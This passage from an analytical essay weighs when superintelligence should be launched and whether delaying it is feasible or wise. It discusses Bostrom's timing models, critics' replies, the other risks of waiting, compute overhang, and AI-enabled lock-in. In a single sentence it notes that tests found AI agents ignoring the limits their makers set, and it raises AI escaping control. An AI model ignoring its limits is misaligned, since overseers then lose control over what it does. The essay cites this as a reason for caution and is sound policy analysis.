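where *p*₀ is the AI risk today, *r* is the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, people should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Waiting one more year would lower it by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch. The gain and the loss are about equal at that point, so a longer wait doesn't help.

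Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences. The table shows the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if the AI risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People value each year 3% less than the last | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
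| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already expect many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster research doesn't always justify a longer wait. In the basic model, if the AI risk starts at 50% and halves each year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by just 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces it too little.

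Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. With a 50% starting risk, using 0.75% in the basic formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. This probably overcorrects, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they grow older. A realistic answer lies somewhere in between, but the recommended wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

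### Swift to harbour

In the models above, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once researchers had a system capable of AGI, because they could study the system itself and use it in their work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. On this schedule, if AGI is already available and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is about 16 months, which roughly halves the risk.

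This is why he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. In one of his scenarios, where AGI would otherwise take ten years and the AI risk starts at 20%, people build it immediately, if they can, and then pause for the same 16 months. He would also tie the length of the pause to safety tests, so that people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

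The advice depends on the burst of safety progress arriving on time. If researchers built AGI quickly and found that studying it helped no more than studying earlier systems had, they would have given up years of preparation for nothing. The advice also requires developers to stop just when their product has become most valuable. Bostrom expects leaders to find it easier to choose the length of the final pause than the date of AGI, but competition could prevent them from choosing the length too.

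If medical research had already cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old by the time AGI was available, the best pause in the scenario with a 50% risk would increase from 16 months to about six years. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. People who want a long delay therefore have a good reason to support research on ageing, since fewer people would die during the delay if it succeeded.

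### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

The paper sets aside future generations entirely, which surprised readers who knew Bostrom for arguing that the interests of future people should dominate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the conclusion abhorrent and accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only existing people mattered.

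Häggström also objects that the models include the length and quality of people's lives but mostly leave out what people want. He thinks the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

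Bostrom answered similar objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality and deserves study on its own. He argued that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but their concern for their elderly parents favours hurrying. On the question of who should decide, he compared the analysis to an estimate of the odds of surgery, which a patient can use while still making the final choice. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague endorsement of acceleration, he conceded this was plausible.

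The reply about children and parents is incomplete because many people want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. A model of existing people's life expectancy leaves that wish out. The omission matters most when existing people's interest in living longer conflicts with humanity's survival, as it does when the model's best launch date comes with a 19% chance of extinction.

Häggström's demand for consent is harder to apply than it seems, because a delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as a woman dying of cancer who is made to wait until 2060. Still, most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. Surgery also usually risks only the life of the patient who chose it, whereas an 80-year-old who wants to launch advanced AI now would be risking the life of a 10-year-old who could safely wait.

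### Is delay the safe default?

Some supporters of delay reason that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs any harm to people now alive, so the world should wait when in doubt. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, rejects this. He argues that if nobody has good evidence about what values future AI systems will have, those values could as easily be better than ours as worse. A delay could then do astronomical harm by entrenching human values. He doesn't think a 51% chance that waiting is better should commit the world to a pause, since the next argument might lower it to 49%. He would rather rely on effects that people can estimate with some confidence, such as the deaths that earlier cures would prevent, and he thinks these favour acceleration.

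Barnett is right that "when in doubt, wait" is not a neutral rule. But his symmetry is weaker than it looks, because people have some evidence about how AI systems behave, including tests in which agents ignored the limits their makers had set. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken launch. If people wait ten years and then learn that AI would have had excellent values, they can build it then, but if they launch a hostile superintelligence, they may be unable to undo it. A delay would entrench human values only if it became very hard to end.

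### The risks people run while they wait

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason not to wait too long, because engineered pandemics, nuclear war or some other disaster might destroy civilisation first. Suppose that these dangers add up to 0.05% a year, or about 5% a century, and that a safe superintelligence would end them. Over a 50-year delay, the chance of such a disaster is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. The delay must therefore cut AI risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points to improve humanity's chances. (The exact figure is a little lower if AI risk is high. With an AI risk of 20%, it is about 2 points.)

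| Other existential risk per year | 5-year delay | 50-year delay | 500-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |

*Chance of another existential catastrophe during the delay*

If fifty years of research would cut the AI risk from 40% to 10%, the delay is easily worthwhile in every row. If it would cut the risk only from 4% to 2%, the delay does more harm than good even in the top row. Carlsmith, who uses a figure of 0.1% a year, thinks safety research could easily achieve enough to justify several years of delay, though perhaps not decades. He criticises advocates who would keep waiting even if the AI risk were 1% or less, without asking how fast it was still falling.

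A long delay can be better than none and still be too long. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) shows that humanity should launch AGI once another year of waiting would add as much risk as another year of safety research would remove. If other dangers have a constant yearly rate *λ*, and AI risk declines at rate *r*, that happens when AI risk has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*). For example, if *λ* is 0.05% and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch after about 44 years, when AI risk is just under 0.5%.

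With the same starting risk and the same progress, Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years and a risk of 19%. The results differ only because Bostrom's model counts the deaths of individuals as the harm from waiting, while the other counts the chance that humanity dies out, which is much less likely in any given year. Someone who cares about both will prefer a date in between. Because the two dates are so far apart, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree by decades.

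Binder also warns that governments may be willing to take larger risks than are good for humanity. By the same formula, a government that fears a 1% chance of its own destruction each year would launch once AI risk fell to about 9%. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire if it lowered the risk just enough for that government to launch.

The dangers may not stay constant either. Existing AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, so a pause might leave people in a more dangerous world without the stronger AI that could protect them. But existing AI could also help scientists develop better vaccines and detect outbreaks. And superintelligence might not end the other dangers quickly. If the other dangers pose a 0.05% risk a year and superintelligence only halved it, a 50-year delay would need to cut AI risk by only about 1.25 percentage points to break even.

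### Would never building it be a permanent loss?

Whether giving up superintelligence for ever would be permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense depends on whether people could reach technological maturity without it.

Humanity might still reach its potential during a long delay, but more slowly. Specialised AI could go on helping with particular scientific problems. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international ban with no end date, hope that people with enhanced intelligence could eventually solve alignment, so even they don't seem to want humanity to give up superintelligence for ever. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. Whole-brain emulation might eventually be faster, since digital minds can be copied and sped up, but he thinks it is still far off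 and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Emulations might also become a kind of superintelligence, with many of the same dangers.

A long delay would lose little of humanity's future if humanity survived it. Taking 10,000 years to reach maturity instead of 100 would lose about 1% of a million-year future. But with other existential risks at 0.05% a year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Binder's model similarly implies that if the other dangers never fall below some fixed rate, humanity eventually dies out, so even a very risky launch is better than none.

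But people might make the world safer by other means. If they halved the yearly risk every century, starting from 0.05%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. Humanity could therefore reach most of its potential without superintelligence if people can learn to control pandemics and weapons of mass destruction on their own, but nobody knows whether they can. Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

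Humanity might also survive in comfort and freedom but never do much more. On the invented scale used earlier, that future was worth 40 and a flourishing civilisation 100. If a successful launch would certainly lead to a flourishing civilisation and a failed one to nothing, launching now would be better than never launching as long as the risk of failure was below 60%. For someone who thinks the comfortable future is worth 95, the risk would have to be below 5%. In both cases, though, waiting a while and launching at lower risk would probably be better than launching now or never launching.

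Abstention also causes a permanent loss only if it becomes permanent. A generation that declines to build superintelligence leaves the next one free to choose differently, unless something takes that choice away. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials could keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer at the edge of a cold lake who keeps deciding to wait another minute, because they would always rather leave the danger to their successors. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to expect several more decades of life, so waiting would always suit them. Competition would probably prevent endless postponement if many countries could build superintelligence. Such postponement is more likely under a single international authority with wide discretion over timing, so a very effective ban would also be one of the hardest to end.

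### Harms from enforcing a delay

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. He doesn't think ordinary national regulation is the main problem, since regulators don't have to build what they regulate. An aviation agency, for example, can certify aircraft without building any. But rival governments that don't trust a shared inspector might merge their AI projects into one, or the strongest country might use its military to impose limits on the rest. In either case, the institution that restrained AI could end up controlling the most powerful AI, and a small group might use that position to make its rule permanent.

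One reply is that a race could also concentrate power, by leaving one company or country far ahead. A delay would give people time to build safeguards against that. Carlsmith accepts this, and suggests dividing authority among independent bodies, making their work transparent, and including "sunset clauses", under which their powers expire unless governments renew them. Sunset clauses would help prevent the endless postponement Bostrom describes, but would also give governments regular chances to abandon a delay that was still necessary.

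Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states if they restrained their own companies while others carried on, or if a treaty gave a rival time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to acknowledge this risk. In principle, a treaty could freeze every country at its current level, but a country that is behind has little reason to agree. It would be more likely to accept a common ceiling on capability, but it could then keep improving until it reached the ceiling, so the leader would gradually lose its advantage. How bad this would be depends on how likely the race is to end in disaster, since a lead would help a country little if its own AI escaped its control.

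A third danger is that AI could advance suddenly when the delay ends, because of what researchers call an "overhang". Suppose a treaty forbids companies from training better models for three years but lets chip production and research continue. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, developers will end the pause with about 420 times the effective resources they had at the start. They could then make several years of progress very quickly, which Carlsmith fears could harm a society that had no chance to adapt. This catch-up would also cancel some of the time the pause gained, and the lost time would come later, when researchers had more advanced systems to learn from.

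A treaty can reduce this danger by limiting chips as well as training. If compute were frozen, effective resources would grow 27-fold over the same three years instead of 420-fold. If research also slowed, so that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, they would grow only about 3.4-fold. Regulators could also raise the limits in steps. But most of the measures that prevent an overhang, and the sudden progress it could allow, need the most intrusive enforcement, which can increase the danger of concentrated power.

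Other harms depend on how and when people try to delay AI. Bostrom points out that if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies into the military, where there would be less public scrutiny. A pause could also cause a recession, and people who expect to grow poorer may fight harder over the wealth that exists.

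These harms generally grow with the length and reach of a delay. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which a leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. That would gain far less time than a 50-year ban, but it wouldn't require a permanent world authority.

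## What the difficulty of delay implies for the long-run future

Suppose that advanced AI could permanently limit human potential, that transformative AI is likely within about ten years, and that indefinite delay is politically infeasible. It still doesn't follow that humanity's long-run course will probably depend on how people build AI in the coming years.

One gap is that a long but finite delay might be possible. If governments could delay AI for forty years but not forever, premise 3 would be true, yet people in the 2060s would make the decisions that matter. Premise 2 doesn't exclude this, because some of the forecasts behind it assume no serious effort to slow AI down. But verification and political problems make a forty-year delay unlikely, so the gap is small.

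The larger gap in the argument is the need to show that how people build AI makes a lasting difference. If every way of building it led to the same future, AI could transform the world without anyone's choices about it mattering much.

### What "eventually" leaves open

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimates the long-run importance of an event by multiplying three quantities. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a more formal account of them:

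- *Significance* is the average value that a state of affairs adds to the world per unit of time.
- *Persistence* is how long the state of affairs lasts.
- *Contingency* is how far it depends on the event, rather than coming about anyway.

If advanced AI is inevitable, making it arrive sooner has very little contingency, meaning that almost all of the effect would have happened anyway. Suppose civilisation will have advanced AI for a million years, and somebody makes it arrive ten years early. Only ten of those years depend on that person's action, so the contingency is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. Now suppose a decision puts a democracy rather than a dictatorship in control of the first superintelligence, the effects also last a million years, and there was a 50% chance of the same result without the decision. The contingency is then 50%. If the two changes are equally significant, the decision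 about control matters 50,000 times as much as the decision about timing.

These numbers are invented, and MacAskill and colleagues warn that their framework won't suit every decision. But the example shows why "AI will be built eventually" tells us little about the rest of the long-run future. The arrival of AI is one feature with low contingency, and other features may be much more contingent.

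Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think that nearly everything about technology has low contingency, and their best evidence is simultaneous invention. They point out that two men an ocean apart discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. This is good evidence that somebody else would soon have invented the telephone if Bell hadn't. But only Bell got the patent, and if it had lasted a million years and come with command of the world's armies, it would have mattered a great deal who filed first.

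Drago doubts that invention is so predictable, even in outline. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, which changed the order in which cheap energy sources arrived. He sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Choosing which to develop first could matter even if both are inevitable.

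Who builds superintelligence could matter still more. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the organisation that builds it might gradually become something like a world government. Its staff would have to decide whom the system obeys, and its governing board would probably make the final decision whenever the rules were unclear. The board's voting rules might then determine the balance of power indefinitely. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could bargain for a share of control as long as they supply essential parts of the chip industry.

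People could also influence the pace after AI begins to accelerate its own development. MacAskill expects most leaders, including those of the United States and China, to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since it would threaten their positions. Software is hard to monitor, but power stations and chip factories take time to build and are easy to see. Each country could promise to add only a limited number each year and watch whether the other did the same.

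### The arithmetic of an indefinite ban

Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then 0.98ⁿ, or about 50% for 34 years, 13% for 100 years, and one in 24,000 for 500 years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.003% | Practically none |
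| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 61% |
| One in a million | 693,000 years | 99.99% | 99.95% |

This supports premise 3, but it depends on the yearly chance of the ban ending staying the same. That chance might rise as better algorithms make cheating easier, or fall as inspectors gain experience and the ban comes to seem normal. If it started at 2% and fell steadily, halving every 25 years, the ban would have about a 48% chance of lasting forever.

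A ban that is almost certain to fail within 500 years can still be well worth having. Even at a constant 2% annual chance of failure, it would last 50 years on average, which is far longer than the few years Carlsmith considers plausible and long enough for a great deal of safety research.

### The same arithmetic for tyranny and extinction

A world dictatorship with a 2% yearly chance of falling would also have only a one in 24,000 chance of lasting 500 years. Someone who thinks a ban must fail because all human arrangements fail therefore has to explain why a dictatorship wouldn't. Otherwise, the reasoning that supports premise 3 weakens premise 1.

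Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, builds this worry into a model of the far future. The model includes later events that may wipe out whatever difference people make today, which Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events" (Global Priorities Institute, *Summary*). In one comparison, he weighs spending $1 million on preventing an existential catastrophe against spending it on public health in poor countries. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, prevention does more expected good only if nullifying events happen less than about once in 7,400 years. At 2% a year, they would be roughly 150 times more frequent than that threshold.

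Extinction mostly avoids the difficulty of sustaining a ban year after year, because it has to happen only once. But MacAskill, in his earlier essay for Forethought, doubts that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If other mammals survived, he thinks some species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually, and if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling here. If he is right, extinction would still be permanent for humanity, but reducing the risk of it would add less to the total amount of civilisation than it seems.

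Tyranny needs a different explanation. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could give a regime the stability that human institutions lack by removing the usual causes of collapse. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has any experience of a political institution that reliable.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that anything could be locked in for ever, because even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to "for ever", but a billion years of tyranny would satisfy premise 1 for any practical purpose.

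If AI has even a modest chance of making a regime that stable, the exception is enough to support premise 1, which claims only that permanent loss could happen. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship has a 5% chance of lasting a million years and a 95% chance of lasting 50. Its expected duration is about 50,000 years, nearly all of it from the 5%. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion, or who won't base decisions on small probabilities of enormous outcomes, can reasonably reject this route to permanent loss. They would then have to rest premise 1 mainly on extinction.

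### Could a ban use the same means?

If AI can make a dictatorship permanent, it might make a ban permanent too. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-run institution could enforce indefinitely. Rival countries could also include a ban on superintelligence in an AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes, so that they would not have to trust each other to comply.

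An obvious difficulty is that people would have to stop AI before they had the AI that could reliably enforce the ban. This is a good objection to a ban on AGI, though less advanced systems might be enough for some of the enforcement. It is a weaker objection to a ban only on superintelligence, because human-level AI could enforce that. The ban also wouldn't have to be permanent from the start, since governments could extend it in stages, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about an 82% chance of surviving its first ten years.

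To enforce the ban, governments would need AI systems that they could trust with the world's police and armies. Anyone who could build those systems would already have solved much of the problem that the ban was meant to give them time to solve. Enforcing the ban would also be a form of lock-in, and a mistake in the systems' goals might become permanent.

Premise 3 is therefore better supported for human institutions than for every institution people might build. Anyone who fears a lasting AI-backed tyranny can't dismiss a lasting ban as impossible on the grounds that no institution lasts. They can still object that the ban would be too dangerous or would have to start too soon.

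### Ought implies can

The principle that nobody has a duty to do what is infeasible for them, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can", rules out fewer duties than people often suppose. Governments that can't sustain a ban for 500 years may still be able to sustain one for five, and may have a duty to do that. Being unwilling is also different from being unable. MacAskill describes lock-ins in which rulers could change society but never will. If being unwilling counted as being unable, a dictator who would never give up power would have no duty to give it up. Likewise, a president who could negotiate a treaty but prefers not to can't use the principle as an excuse.

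Campaigners can't make the president's choice, so they have to factor the president's reluctance into their chances of success. For them, feasibility is a probability that their own work may change. MacAskill admits that a joint AI project with China now looks "extremely politically infeasible". But he points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after fighting several wars. These examples show that such changes can happen, but because he doesn't count the enemies who stayed enemies, they don't show how often.

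The difficulty of delaying advanced AI can even be a reason to work harder at it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are to begin with. They answer, in part, that if technology makes a disastrous failure to cooperate more likely, finding ways to cooperate becomes more important. By this reasoning, the rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty harder to reach but is also a reason to put more effort into reaching one.

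### When a long shot is worth taking

Carlsmith argues that we should judge an attempt to delay AI by the expected value of the additional effort, so an attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of backfiring, perhaps by concentrating power or helping a reckless rival, and raising the risk by 2 points. The expected increase is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the attempt changes nothing in the remaining 70% of cases, it reduces the risk by 0.1 points on average, which makes it barely worthwhile if it has no other downsides.

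Small changes to these invented numbers reverse the verdict.

| Chance of success | Cut in risk | Chance of backfiring | Rise in risk | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 20% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 30% | 2 points | −0.1 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 20% | 2 points | −0.15 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 20% | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| 2% | 20 points | 10% | 1 point | 0.3 points |

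The attempt in the last row will almost certainly fail, yet it is three times as valuable as the one in the first row. Anyone who rejected all plans with less than a 5% chance of success would reject this more valuable attempt without looking at the other columns. Campaigners should also care about the chance of backfiring as much as the chance of success, because in the first example the attempt does harm on average once the chance of backfiring exceeds 25%.

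Few people decide whether the whole attempt to delay AI happens. A small organisation might raise the chance of success from 10% to 10.1% and the chance of backfiring from 20% to 20.2%, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that reduction would save 80,000 lives on average. But if the same staff could reduce the risk by 0.002 points through alignment research, they should do that instead. Carlsmith thinks both delay and alignment are worth serious effort by this standard.

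### Building the brakes

Governments could build the means to slow AI down now and decide later whether to stop it, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), Malo Bourgon conceded that the political will to stop frontier development doesn't exist, but he still wanted countries to develop the technical, institutional and legal capacity to stop it.

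An invented example shows how much the option to pause later might be worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous, in which case a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If the next generation is safe, a pause would do as much harm as raising the risk by 3 points. Pausing now gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6 points on average. Waiting for evidence and pausing only if there is danger gains 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, provided that a later pause always works.

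A later pause might fail because the evidence comes too late or leaders ignore it. If it works half the time it is needed, waiting gains 2 points, which is still better than pausing now. If it works less than 40% of the time, pausing now is better, provided that governments can do it. The case for waiting depends on good tests, prompt decisions and a treaty that is nearly ready to sign, all of which are harder to achieve the faster AI improves.

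The power to delay AI can also do harm. Officials might use it to favour one company, or use it when there is no danger. If such misuse happened 10% of the time and raised the risk by 2 percentage points, it would reduce the expected benefit of having that power by 0.2 percentage points.

The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a similar approach for AI policy in general. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate well later. *Radical Optionality* calls for strong institutions, flexible legal powers and access to the information regulators would need. This should be easier to pass than a pause because it asks companies to give up much less. But a government could spend years preparing and never decide it is time to act, which is another reason to settle the warning signs in advance, as Sharpe suggests.

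Temporary agreements, like the sunset clauses Carlsmith suggests, can also keep options open. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the US-led project. An AI treaty with a renewable five-year limit might likewise attract members, because it would need much less trust than a permanent ban.

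### Preparing for AI and giving up on delay

The weak conclusion, that people should prepare for advanced AI, is well supported and doesn't require premise 3. Even if a delay had a 50% chance of working, people would need to prepare in case it failed, and a successful delay would be of little use unless they spent the time preparing.

Some supporters of a ban, who see little hope in alignment research, think people worried about AI should work almost entirely on stopping it. Carlsmith agrees that this would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity can survive only with a ban lasting several decades. He doesn't think anyone should be that confident, and the evidence on verification gives another reason for doubt. If a ban is likely to last only a few years, what people learn about alignment in those years could determine what happens when it ends.

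Premise 3 doesn't support the strong conclusion that nobody should try to slow AI down, because the impossibility of a 500-year ban is no evidence that governments can't delay AI by a few useful years. Grace lists an objection that overlooks the possibility of a shorter delay: is the plan to build powerful AI "never" and die when the Sun swallows the Earth?

Inevitability is also a poor reason to speed AI up. Barnett and colleagues argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. But if it will arrive anyway, hastening it gains only a few years, just as delaying it does. Those years can matter a great deal to someone waiting for a cure, but then a delay of the same length can also matter for safety research.

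Critics can still argue that delay would do more harm than good, whether or not it is feasible. This claim supports the strong conclusion only if it holds for short delays as well as long ones. It is most plausible to people who think the risk from AI is already low, or that more time would hardly reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects two years of research to halve it has little reason to accept the strong conclusion, even if they are certain that no ban could last a century.
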